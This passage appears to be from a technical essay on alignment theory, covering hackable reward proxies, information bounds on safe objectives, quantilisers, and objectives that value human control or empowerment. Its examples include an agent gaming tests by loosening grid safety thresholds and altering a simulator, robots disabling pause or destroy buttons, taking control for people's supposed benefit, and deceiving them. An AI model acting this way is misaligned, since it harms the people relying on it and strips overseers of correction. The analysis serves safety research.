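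This result shows how demanding the standard is, but not that every other proxy is dangerous. The definition doesn't distinguish a tiny loss from a total one. A proxy that is never wrong by more than 0.001 will usually be hackable, but maximising it loses at most 0.2% of the highest possible total. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a milder definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. It applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward function, and counts one as hackable only if the best policy for the proxy earns less true reward than a chosen reference policy. This is similar to Neth's comparison with the present state of the world.

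### Which kind of closeness people can check

The thin spike doesn't contradict the limit that Tětek and colleagues proved, because the proxy with the spike is wrong by 1 at the worst state. Keeping the error small at every state is enough for a good result, but people would find that very hard to confirm. They can estimate from a random sample how often a proxy is wrong, or how wrong it is on average, but neither estimate rules out a rare, enormous error. A strong optimiser may look for the states where the proxy is far too high.

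In a finite world, limiting the average error also limits the largest error. With four equally likely states, an average error of at most 0.025 guarantees that no single error exceeds 0.1. With a million equally likely states, the same guarantee requires an average error of at most one ten-millionth. In a continuous world, limiting the average error doesn't limit the largest error without further assumptions about the functions.

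One possible assumption is that neither function changes too quickly from one state to the next, which would rule out very thin spikes. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* gives an upper limit on regret for such reward functions, and this limit tends to 0 as the EPIC distance does. *STARC* (2023) uses its own distance measure and derives a lower limit on the worst-case regret between reward functions that are a given distance apart. A distance that supports both upper and lower limits is a more informative measure of alignment precision than the share of states on which two functions agree.

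But smoothness helps much less when the world has many dimensions. Suppose a proxy is wrong by 1 at a corner of the world, and the error stays at one half or more until some coordinate has changed by at least an eighth of its range. With one coordinate, at least an eighth of all states have an error that large, so a few dozen random checks would almost certainly find one. With ten coordinates, as few as one state in a billion might. Testers could do better by searching for states with high proxy scores, since a powerful agent will seek those out. But to be sure of finding the error first, they would have to search about as well as the agent.

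None of these results gives the probability that training will produce a bad proxy. Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but they say their spiked proxy isn't particularly natural, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. To calculate a probability, one would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible proxy. Assuming that training favours simple functions isn't enough to determine this, because how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it. One can make the probability of any given proxy as high or as low as one likes by choosing a suitable language.

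Even purely random errors can be mostly harmless or disastrous. Suppose that at the four-state junction, one state chosen at random gets a random score between 0 and 1. The agent crashes the trains only if that state is the crash and its new score is above 0.9. The probability of this is 2.5%, and the average loss of human value is 0.075. Now suppose there are a million states, nearly all of them worthless and the best worth 0.9, and that 1% of them get random scores. About 10,000 states then have wrong scores, about 1,000 of them above 0.9. A strong maximiser will almost certainly choose one of these 1,000 and end up with a worthless state, even though the proxy scores 99% of states correctly.

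The errors of a trained system are unlikely to be independent random numbers like these. They may follow a pattern that makes them either rare or concentrated among the highest scores. Working out which is more likely requires evidence about the errors that training produces. The danger also depends on how hard the agent searches, which is why Cross and colleagues favour designs that limit optimisation pressure, such as quantilisers, over relying only on tests before deployment.

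## How much information a safe objective needs

Closeness can also be measured by how much a designer has told the agent about what people want. Marklund and colleagues use this measure to argue that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed consequentialist objective tends to cause catastrophe. Under their conditions, a safe objective must contain more information about people's preferences than any designer could realistically supply. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions, so the danger comes from the agent's competence.

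### Two baselines

In the model, the true reward function r\* gives each outcome a score between −1 and 1. The designer supplies the proxy r̂ before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns exactly how likely each policy is to produce each outcome and maximises the proxy.

Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines. One is the contemporary value, V₀, the best expected true reward from a policy that contains no information about the environment or people's preferences. For instance, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there, which would be useless but would leave the world much as it was.

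The primordial value, V̄, is the highest expected true reward that can result when a fully informed agent competently pursues an objective unrelated to people's preferences. Suppose a superintelligent robot maximised the output of an untrained network that turns camera images into scores. It would rearrange the world to produce whatever images scored highest, and the result might look nothing like the world we know. Marklund and colleagues expect V̄ to be close to 0 and V₀ to be much higher.

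Performance counts as catastrophic here if the expected true reward falls below a threshold V†. This threshold can lie between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the second baseline. A catastrophe in this sense need not be the worst possible result, since an agent that maximised −r\* could do far more harm.

Marklund and colleagues' main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If it does nothing, engineers go on running the grid as they do now. Random actions would cause little trouble, since it takes skill even to get a code change accepted. But suppose the proxy rewards having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that happen when sensor readings cross a safety threshold, so a skilled agent loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes.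 These changes raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually patch a failure once someone has identified it, but they think there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance.

### The lower bound

Their main theorem states that if the agent avoids catastrophe, the mutual information between the proxy and the true reward function satisfies

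I(r\*; r̂) ≥ D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2) / p.

The numerator is a divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. In bits, it is

D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

It is 0 when a and b are equal and grows as b shrinks towards 0. It roughly reflects how much information someone needs to identify a safe outcome.

The denominator depends on what the agent can achieve. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring about exactly that outcome. The designer doesn't know the environment, so the theorem averages this probability over all the environments the designer considers possible. p is the largest of these averages across all outcomes.

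A simplified version of the proof shows why low attainability makes the requirement so large. Suppose every outcome has one of a million labels, and the agent can attain only outcomes with one randomly drawn label. One outcome in a thousand is safe and has a reward of 1, and the rest have a reward of 0. The agent then picks the attainable outcome that scores highest on the proxy. If the proxy contains no information about outcomes with the drawn label, the agent's choice is safe only one time in a thousand.

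The designer therefore needs a contingency plan that covers a great many labels, although only one will ever matter. Identifying a safe outcome with certainty takes about 10 bits per label, since log₂ 1,000 is about 10. Being right half the time takes at least 4 bits per label, so a million labels need at least 4 million bits, or about half a megabyte.

The table gives the bound for a threshold of 0.5, with invented values for the other two quantities.

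| Greatest attainability p | Baseline term V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.001 | Baseline term = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.5 kilobytes | 1.1 kilobytes |
| One in a million | 0.5 megabytes | 1.1 megabytes |
| One in a trillion | 0.5 terabytes | 1.1 terabytes |

Making the baseline term a thousand times smaller only roughly doubles the requirement, but making outcomes a million times less attainable multiplies it by a million.

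### When the requirement is prohibitive

Half a megabyte is about the length of a novel. A choice between two outcomes gives at most one bit, so collecting that much information would take at least 4 million comparisons, which a large company could arrange. Half a terabyte would take at least 4 trillion, or about 500 from every person alive. Existing text might supply some of this information, but only where it reveals what people want. On these figures, the requirement is manageable at one in a million, very demanding at one in a trillion, and hopeless well beyond that.

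Marklund and colleagues expect specifying a safe objective to be hopeless for the coding agent. They suggest that describing one outcome, which here is a whole stream of observations, might take terabytes. Since each outcome is very unlikely to be attainable, the contingency plan might need to include millions or billions of them. The terabyte figure is questionable, because picking out a safe outcome can take much less information than describing it in full. If one outcome in a million were safe, about 20 bits would be enough to pick one out, however long its full description was. Terabytes would be needed only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare. But the contingency plan could be enormous even if each outcome took few bits to pick out, because low attainability alone can greatly increase the number of outcomes it needs.

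The bound also applies only to objectives that score outcomes. An instruction to do nothing, for example, would take very few bits and preserve the contemporary value, but it would make the agent useless.

### How far generalisation helps

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. This assumption can make the bound much larger. Suppose the coding agent's log includes the results of 40 coin tosses that the agent can't influence and nobody cares about. There are about 1.1 trillion possible sequences, so no exact outcome can have an attainability above about one in a trillion. With a baseline term of 0.001, the bound then exceeds half a terabyte.

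A sensible proxy would ignore them. Marklund and colleagues prove a second theorem for an extreme form of such generalisation, in which outcomes fall into known groups, with the same reward within each group and independent rewards across groups. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the greatest attainability of any group, where a group's attainability is the probability that the agent can bring about some outcome in it.

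They still think generalisation is unlikely to solve the problem. Their argument concerns environments where nothing happens by chance. In these, they expect similar outcomes to be about equally attainable. If the agent could bring about either every outcome in a group or none, the group would be no more attainable than a single outcome, and the bound would be just as large.

The coins are a counterexample to the argument that generalisation won't help. Suppose their results are already fixed but the designer doesn't know them. Of all the histories in which the grid runs well, the agent can bring about only those that match these results. Each exact history therefore has an attainability of about one in a trillion, but if the agent can keep the grid running whatever the coins show, the whole group of histories in which the grid runs well has an attainability of 1. The bound falls from half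 a terabyte to 4 bits. Much of what a real log records, such as the weather and customers' requests, varies in the same way. The argument is weak for outcomes that differ mainly in things the agent doesn't control.

The problem is harder for outcomes that depend on unfamiliar technology, because people may have no settled opinion about many of them and the designer can't know which ones a superintelligent agent will find possible. A designer might try to avoid this by giving the highest score to one familiar group, such as all futures where the grid runs as it does today. But the proxy would have to recognise that group correctly even when the agent searched for strange futures that only looked like it, such as one where an altered simulator reports a healthy grid. Four bits would not be enough to ensure this, since the theorem gives only a minimum and assumes that everyone already knows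 where the groups begin and end.

*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) studies systems that choose among possible responses. It defines the "alignment dimension" of a set of possible reward functions as, roughly, the largest number of pairs of responses for which the set allows every combination of preferences. If there is no largest number, no finite set of training examples is enough to learn what people prefer. This is the case when rewards are independent across infinitely many outcomes. But if people judged outcomes only by which of 20 known kinds they belonged to, and each kind was either good or bad, 20 bits would specify their preferences. How much information a safe objective needs therefore depends largely on how regular human preferences are, especially about outcomes nobody has seen.

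The theorem also assumes that the designer knows less than real designers do. It assumes that what people want is independent of what is attainable, and that the designer can't use knowledge of the actual environment to choose the proxy. In the example with a million labels, a designer who knew which label would come up would need information about only that label. Real designers know a great deal about the world, though much less about what a far more capable agent could do in it. The remaining assumptions are that the agent knows its environment perfectly, optimises without limit and never receives a new objective. Relaxing these last assumptions suggests some remedies.

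### Applying less optimisation pressure

Marklund and colleagues show that a proxy with very little information can still be useful if the agent doesn't optimise it too hard. Their agent starts from a base distribution P₀, which spreads its choices evenly over the best uninformed policies. It then maximises

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (divergence from P₀),

where λ is the optimisation pressure. The solution is the Boltzmann optimiser from the railway junction, applied to policies, with λ as the optimising power.

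They call their result Goldilocks' law. As long as some of the base policies may be better than others, then for any limit on the information in the proxy, however small, there is a proxy within that limit and a pressure above 0 for which the agent does better than V₀. To prove this, they use a proxy made of a faint copy of r\* plus random noise. The noise is as likely to raise the scores of bad policies as of good ones, so a slight push towards higher proxy scores improves the true reward on average.

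Despite its name, the law guarantees only that some suitable proxy exists. The improvement might be tiny, and the designer still has to find the right pressure. Some proxies do harm at any pressure. At the railway junction, for instance, the proxy scores and human values of the four states are slightly negatively correlated, so even the lightest push towards the proxy lowers the average human value.

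Errors in the proxy matter less under less pressure. If the proxy overrates a policy by 0.1, the agent multiplies that policy's relative probability by an unwanted factor of exp(0.1λ), which is about 1.1 at λ = 1 and about 22,000 at λ = 100. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives an exact expression for the reward a language model loses when developers align it with a proxy under this kind of constraint. The proxy's error appears in the same exponential in that expression.

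Developers already limit optimisation in two ways, which Marklund and colleagues interpret as limits on how much the agent learns about its environment. One is to keep a policy close to a base policy. In the final stages of training, for example, developers often penalise a language model for moving away from its pretrained version. The system may then miss good behaviour that the base policy would almost never produce. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) proves an upper limit on the possible gain when the base policy contains no information about the rewards. The limit depends on the number of comparisons people supply and on how far the policy may move, whatever method developers use to fit the proxy.

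The other way is early stopping, where developers let the agent learn for only a limited time. They give up any real improvements that would have come later, and they have to decide when to stop. The proxy score is a poor guide because it may keep rising after the true reward has started to fall. Developers then usually deploy the system with its parameters frozen. A frozen system isn't explicitly optimising anything, but it may behave as though it were, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when such systems are safe.

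### Quantilisers

Quantilisers limit optimisation more strictly by picking at random from the best-scoring ordinary actions. A base distribution defines what is ordinary, for example by listing the actions a person might take and how likely each one is. A quantiliser picks from the top-scoring fraction q of this distribution, in proportion to the base probabilities. At q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it approaches a maximiser restricted to actions the base distribution includes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), which announced Jessica Taylor's work on the idea, describes the result as a compromise between a person and a maximiser.

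A quantiliser can make any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. This guarantees that the expected harm from anything the proxy ignores is also at most 1/q times what it was under the base distribution.

Suppose the proxy scores of ordinary plans are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each score equals the plan's real benefit. One plan in a million scores 1 but causes a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm.

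| Plans the agent chooses from | Average benefit | Chance of disaster | Benefit minus expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (imitation) | 0.50 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.95 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.94 |
| Top 1% | 0.995 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.90 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.9995 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00 |
| The disastrous plan only | 1 | Certain | −999 |

The best choice here is about the top 4.5%, which gives 0.96. But finding this cutoff requires knowing how common and how harmful disasters are. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) likewise uses a threshold that the designer sets in advance. It lists a quantilising agent that adapts its own threshold as an open question.

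A penalty on average divergence gives weaker protection than a quantiliser. Choosing from the top 1% moves an agent log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, away from the base distribution. If designers allowed any policy within 6.6 bits of that distribution, and the proxy scored the disaster far above everything else, the agent could choose the disaster about 38% of the time. A quantiliser would choose it at most one time in 10,000. Because the divergence is averaged over the agent's choices, the agent can make one rare action vastly more likely if it otherwise stays close to the base distribution.

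Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that a quantiliser's guarantee depends on which way the proxy errs. The guarantee works well if the proxy can overrate actions but never underrates them. If the proxy can also underrate actions by up to c, the guaranteed result falls by a further c(1 − q)/q. With c = 0.1 and q = 1%, that is 9.9, far more than the benefit in the table. This loss can occur when the base actions look acceptable on average only because hidden benefits of the low-ranked ones offset hidden harms of the high-ranked ones. The quantiliser then selects the harmful ones. If the proxy can underrate actions without limit, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee.

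Carey also tested approximate quantilisers on three simulated tasks with faulty proxies. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, so an ordinary reinforcement learning agent leaned forward and fell over. The quantilisers earned more true reward than the ordinary agents on all three tasks. A quantiliser that used the top 1% did much better than plain imitation at hopping, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. The experiments therefore support limiting optimisation more clearly than they support choosing quantilisers over imitation.

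Repeated decisions weaken the protection. If an agent makes ten choices in a row, each from the top 10%, a particular sequence of actions can be up to 10¹⁰ times more likely than in the base distribution. Choosing one complete policy from the top 10% of policies instead keeps the factor at 10, but requires a trustworthy distribution over complete policies.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. It compares a quantiliser to someone who takes an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. This is safe because the heap is mostly good. Human behaviour may provide a similarly safe distribution for ordinary tasks, but not for curing a disease that nobody knows how to cure. If the base distribution almost never includes a cure, a cautious quantiliser will almost never find one. How to train a quantiliser is also an open problem,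 as a co-author of the risk-aversion proposal commented in Forethought's newsletter.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects limits on the amount of optimisation because they sacrifice too much capability for the safety they provide, restricting an agent's planning on every task, including harmless ones. It is more favourable to short planning horizons, which limit only some kinds of plan. The objection to limiting optimisation is reasonable when the limits apply to everything a system does. It is less persuasive when they apply only to a few high-stakes decisions, where giving up 5% of the benefit to avoid a disaster may be worthwhile.

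### Learning preferences during operation

A designer who can keep teaching the agent doesn't need a complete contingency plan. In the example with a million labels, the agent could first find out which label is attainable and then ask about outcomes with that label. About 10 bits would then identify a safe outcome, instead of the 4 million bits needed in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the agent could get this information from feedback by people who watch it act, from questions it asks when it is uncertain, and from evidence in the environment about people's wishes. They have no theorem about when this averts catastrophe and name that question as a priority for future research.

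Asking people reduces the information the objective needs only if the agent asks before doing anything irreversible and people understand the outcomes they are asked to judge. Marklund and colleagues' calculation also leaves out the agent's reason to stop people from changing its proxy, because the objective never changes in their model.

The agent also has to know when to ask. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025), a preprint, studies feedback that is misleading in some fraction of situations. A learner that can ask only a limited number of questions may be unable to tell two reward functions apart. For example, if the feedback is misleading in one of every 10,000 situations, a learner that asks about 1,000 random situations will miss all the misleading ones about 90% of the time. The preprint proves that a learner can overcome this if it has a source of information about where the feedback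 is unreliable, because it can direct its questions there. Finding such a source may be most of the difficulty in practice.

People's answers can also mislead more systematically. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that learned reward functions often mix people's final goals with their beliefs about how to achieve them. They construct an example where even a slight mixture leads to severe misalignment. In a simpler case, someone wants a robot to cook one dinner, worth 1, but the robot also learns a reward of 0.01 for every step on which it has ingredients. Cooking uses them up. With a discount factor of 0.999, keeping the ingredients for ever is worth 0.01/(1 − 0.999) = 10, so the robot never cooks. With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping them is worth only 0.1, and it cooks at once. More comparisons of the same kind might not correct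 the mistake, because people do prefer a kitchen with food in it when they expect someone to cook.

Designers can also make an agent hand over control when something goes wrong. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that explores under the guidance of trusted mentors. When a simple, specified sign of catastrophe first appears, the agent immediately yields to a mentor, who can take any precaution, including shutting it down. Specifying this sign requires far less information than fully describing what people want, but it helps only if the sign appears early enough for the mentor to act. If the sign also covers good results that no mentor could achieve, the agent won't achieve them either.

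## Objectives that value human control

People may want to run their own affairs as well as have good lives. If the intended utility function includes their say over the future, an agent that takes control destroys part of what it was meant to produce, however well it uses its power afterwards. Preventing a takeover then overlaps with making sure that an agent uses power as intended, because taking control is itself a bad use of power.

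### How much weight control needs

A variant of the earlier model of an agent with a foreign utility can illustrate this. The agent now wants nothing foreign, and its utility function is

(1 − w) × welfare + w × human control,

with each part on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent takes control, it is sure to succeed, welfare is 1 and human control is 0. If it leaves people in control, human control is 1 and people achieve a welfare of h. Taking control is worth 1 − w and leaving people in control is worth (1 − w)h + w, so the agent leaves them in control only if

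w > (1 − h)/(2 − h).

The last column of the table gives the change in intended utility if an agent that ignores control takes over, assuming that people's true weight on control is 0.4.

| Welfare people achieve (h) | Weight on control must exceed | Effect of a takeover on intended utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | −0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | +0.20 |

When people do nearly as well as the agent could, the agent needs only a rough idea of how much they value control. A weight of 0.1, a quarter of the true figure, is enough. At h = 0.5, an error of 0.07 can lead it to take over. The required precision therefore rises with the agent's advantage. But a takeover also becomes less bad by people's own standards, because extra welfare makes up for more of the lost control. In the bottom row, even an agent with exactly the intended function takes control.

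The threshold never exceeds one half, so an agent that puts more than that weight on human control would leave people in control even if its idea of welfare is wrong. It might, for example, think that people would achieve nothing worthwhile, so that h is 0 by its own standards. The agent's objective then has to specify the weight and the concept of control precisely, but it needs much less precision about welfare.

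Designers could set the weight high to be safe, but the agent might then leave people in control when a takeover would be better by their own standards. Suppose people's true weight is 0.2, the agent's is 0.6, and people on their own would achieve a tenth of the possible welfare. The agent leaves them in control, which is worth 0.28 by their standards, while a takeover would have been worth 0.8. The agent can reduce this loss by helping people while they stay in charge, which raises h.

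### Weights and constraints

If the objective gives control a weight of one half or less, a large enough gain in welfare outweighs the loss of control. An agent with an absolute constraint instead rejects every plan that leaves people with less than a set amount of control, and maximises welfare among the remaining plans. It would leave people in control in every row of the table, and designers wouldn't need to know w.

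A constraint to preserve human control would need a definition of control, a minimum level of it and a rule about risk. If the constraint allows no risk, it may rule out every action, a worry Carlsmith has about absolute rules in general. If it allows risks up to a limit, the agent has no reason to prefer a smaller risk within that limit.

Another option is to give a total loss of human control the lowest possible score without forbidding partial losses. Let c be the share of control that people keep, and suppose welfare falls linearly from 1 to h as c rises from 0 to 1. An agent that maximises welfare^(1 − w) × c^w never takes all control, because the product would be 0. But it leaves people only a share of w/(1 − h), or all control if that figure is above 1. With w = 0.1, people keep all control at h = 0.9, a fifth at h = 0.5 and a tenth at h = 0. As the agent's advantage grows and h falls,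 people therefore lose most of their control.

### Human power as an objective

All of this assumes a numerical measure of human control. The oldest candidate is "empowerment", which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the capacity of the channel from a person's actions to later states of the world, meaning the most information, in bits, that the actions could carry about those states. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable futures the person can choose between. Someone with eight doors to eight different rooms has 3 bits of empowerment. If a builder bricks up four of the doors, they have 2 bits.

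Empowerment is defined without reference to goals, so an agent can try to increase a person's empowerment without knowing what the person wants. Salge and Polani suggested in 2017 that robots could follow three rules of thumb based on empowerment in place of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. One of the rules was to keep the human's empowerment high. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models that help people write code. Its method trains the model to complete predictable text and stop where the text becomes less predictable, so that the programmer doesn't have to write the boilerplate but still makes the design decisions.

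Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, bring goals back in. Their robot has a list of goals that a person might have, but it never guesses which one the person does have. For each goal g, it estimates V(g), the probability that the person would attain the goal if they pursued it. The estimate allows for the person's habits, limited rationality and beliefs about what others will do. The person's power, in bits, is

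W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the goals on the list. If a person can attain any of k goals for certain, and none of the others, W is log₂ k. Heitzig and Potham set ζ to 2, which favours reliable options. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

### A fair total across people and time

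An agent that affects many people also needs a way to combine their power. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive one from a list of requirements. It shouldn't matter which person has which level of power. Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one should raise the total, as long as their order doesn't change. Adding an all-powerful person to the population should make no difference. If a common delay reduces all of everyone's chances by the same factor, the ranking of situations should stay the same. With a few more technical conditions, these requirements leave only one form for the total at a given moment:

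P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where I is one person's power, which has the same form as W but discounts goals that take longer to attain, and the sum runs over people. A larger ξ gives more protection to the least powerful.

Similar requirements lead to the long-term total

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵘ 2^(−ηP))^ρ],

where the sum runs over time steps u from the present onwards, P is the total at each step, γ is the robot's discount factor and E is the average over possible futures. The parameter η penalises uneven power over time, and ρ penalises uncertainty. The robot then favours actions with a higher L without always taking the best one. Heitzig and Potham chose this softer rule partly because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power.

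The total is meant to protect a person's last choice. With ξ = 1, if two people have 1 bit each, no increase in one person's power can make up for reducing the other's to 0 bits. The sum in P is ½ + ½ = 1 before the change and more than 1 afterwards, and a larger sum means less total power. But the protection can fail with three people. If each starts with 1 bit, the sum is 1.5. If one then drops to 0 bits and the others rise to 3 bits each, it falls to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, so the robot prefers the change. In general, the protection holds against gains to at most 2^ξ − 1 others who also start with 1 bit. For it to hold among eight billion people, ξ would have to be about 33, and the robot's objective would then depend almost entirely on the person with the least power.

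The 2026 paper also considers using the total as a constraint while the robot pursues some other objective, such as assisting whoever it works for. In one version, an action is permissible only if its expected future is at least as good, by this measure, as one in which total human power stays at its present level forever. Because this constrains an average, it still allows risks. Suppose one person can attain any of 1,024 goals, which is 10 bits, and the other parameters are 1. The robot could risk permanently reducing the person to 0 bits if the chance of this was below about one in a thousand and the gain otherwise was large enough. If the person started with 1 bit, the chance could be nearly one half. Heitzig and Potham also warn that stricter versions, such as a rule that power must never fall, might leave the robot with no permissible action.

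### What such an agent would do

In several toy problems, this objective leads to sensible behaviour. A robot that maximised channel capacity would offer people as many options as possible, because channel capacity is calculated as if they used every option perfectly. Heitzig and Potham's objective accounts for people making more mistakes with longer menus. At one level of human rationality (β = 3 in their model), a menu of 5 options gives 1.8 bits of power, a menu of 19 gives 2.4, and a menu of 100 gives only 1.5, so the robot would offer about 19. But a person choosing from 19 options would get the one they wanted only 53% of the time, and many people would rather have a shorter menu they could use reliably. Raising ζ from 2 to 3 halves the length of the menu and raises the success rate to about 70%.

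The robot also asks for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and confirms wrongly just as often, with a discount factor of 0.99. If the robot obeys at once, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.89. If it asks once, the chance is 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly because of the delay. The robot will also commit in advance to how it will respond to certain commands, since people can plan better when they know how it will react.

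The 2025 version was tested in a small simulated grid. A locked door separated a person from the square they wanted to reach, and only the robot could open it. The robot didn't know the person's goal and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This clearly shows that an agent can help without knowing what someone wants. But the robot had nothing to gain from controlling the person, so the experiment doesn't test whether it would give up an advantage to leave them in charge.

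Heitzig and Potham hope that corrigibility will follow from the objective without a separate rule, but in their model it follows only in part. A person can press a pause button or a destroy button, and the robot can disable either. The pause button adds 1 bit to the person's power, because it lets them choose whether the robot runs. But if the robot's help normally adds d bits, the person loses those bits whenever they pause it.

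As in the model with a weight on control, a more useful agent has more reason to resist correction. With the parameters ξ, η and ρ at 1 and a discount factor near 1, the formula for L implies that the robot keeps the pause button only if p × (2^d − 1) is below about 1, where p is the chance at each step that the person will want the robot paused and d is the number of bits the robot adds. A robot that adds 1 bit always keeps the button. One that adds 3 bits keeps it if p is below about 14%, and one that adds 10 bits only if p is below about 0.1%. (The paper gives roughly one in eleven for 10 bits, but it applies a power law to the number of bits, where the formula for L requires an exponential.) The robot usually disables the destroy button, since destruction would end its help permanently.

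### When the measure is wrong

An agent that maximises a measure of human power is still optimising a proxy. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how badly one such proxy, channel capacity, can fail. In one example, a person has one of four possible goals and three time steps in which to act. A robot can let them play with a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals. At each step they can flip one switch or do nothing, so they can produce 8³ = 512 histories, or 9 bits. Alternatively, the robot can freeze the board and let them reach any one of the four goals at any step, which allows only 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises capacity chooses the board, and the person can't attain any goal.

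A second failure affects measures based on how much the outcome reveals about a person's goal. Suppose a device carries out either of two requests correctly 90% of the time and otherwise does nothing. If someone swaps the wiring, the person gets the opposite of their request 90% of the time and never gets what they asked for. An observer who knows about the swap can still infer the request from the result just as well, so the measure stays at 0.9 bits. A measure based on attaining goals, like Heitzig and Potham's, detects both failures. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim such a measure is a safe objective by itself, and note that a robot could exploit the choice of goals on the list.

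The list matters because it determines which differences between outcomes count as separate options. If it has an entry for each of 100 shades of wall paint, a person with access to a good paint shop gets 6.6 bits from the paint, while someone who can choose freely among eight careers gets only 3 from that choice. The robot might then provide paint and neglect careers, giving people options that nobody wants. Heitzig and Potham recognise that splitting some goals more finely than others distorts the result. They suggest that a robot could weight each goal by how likely people are to have it, and update the weights as it learns. That would help with the paint, but the robot would again have to learn what people want, which the approach was meant to avoid.

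People also disagree about what control consists of. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests language-model assistants on 3,000 simulated user queries, acknowledges that opinions vary widely on which behaviours support human agency. An assistant that refuses to make someone's decision for them might be protecting their control or failing to do what they asked.

### Power gathered on people's behalf

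An agent that wants people to have power over a long period has the usual instrumental reasons to protect itself and gain power. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to protect its own existence and functioning, and in some cases to gain power inadvertently. For instance, if it does research and shares the results, it may understand findings that people can't use. They leave open whether this is a problem when people's power is rising too.

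The robot could also take power from people now to give them more later. Suppose a person has 1 bit of power, the robot's discount factor is 0.99, and the other parameters are again 1. Suppose also that the robot can give the person 10 bits for ever by first reducing them to 0 bits for a while. Under the formula for L, the robot prefers to do this if the interruption lasts at most 68 steps. If the person starts with 5 bits, the limit is 3 steps, and if they already have 10, there is nothing to gain. People who start with little power are therefore the most exposed to a benevolent takeover. Byrnes's agent, which wants people to *remain* in control, would reject the plan in every case.

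The measure also counts what people can attain given how the robot will behave. An overwhelmingly powerful robot that always complied with requests would give people a high score, even if they could do nothing without it and nothing could stop it if its behaviour changed. Many people wouldn't call that being in control. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot plan as though there were a small probability that it might break down or turn into an agent that minimises human power. It would then have a reason to keep people from depending on it. The strength of that reason depends on the probability, which designers must choose well.

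The robot may also deceive people. If correct beliefs about one another would lead people into a bad stand-off, the robot might give them false beliefs that make cooperation easier. Their measured power would rise because they could attain more of their goals, but they would be making choices based on what the robot had misled them to believe. Heitzig and Potham mention a penalty for false beliefs about how others will behave as a possible remedy.

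### Conflicts between people

An assistant that increases one person's power can reduce another's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated a grid with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment and compared the bystander's empowerment with its level under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated environments, depending on the condition. This happened because the assistant's objective placed no value on the bystander's options, not because it gave the assistant a reason to harm the bystander.

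Greater capability didn't always make this worse. With the layouts held fixed, the rate of harm varied greatly with the assistant's objective, which is some evidence that a better objective could help. But the simulated bystanders followed fixed policies, while real ones could complain, adapt or move the boxes back.

Counting everyone's power is an obvious improvement. Suppose a robot controls the heating in a room shared by two people, each of whom might want it warm or cold. If the robot always obeys the first person, that person has 1 bit of power. The second gets their way only half the time, by luck, and has −1 bit (with ζ = 2). If the robot tosses a coin to decide whom to obey, each gets their way three quarters of the time and has about 0.17 bits. Heitzig and Potham's combined score is higher with the coin, at −0.8 instead of −1.3. But no arrangement can give both people full control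 over one thermostat, so an agent that values human control still needs a view about who should control what. Heitzig and Potham don't examine one person's power over what another can attain in their 2026 paper. Influence that an agent gathers for one particular party raises further problems.

### Control as a source of information

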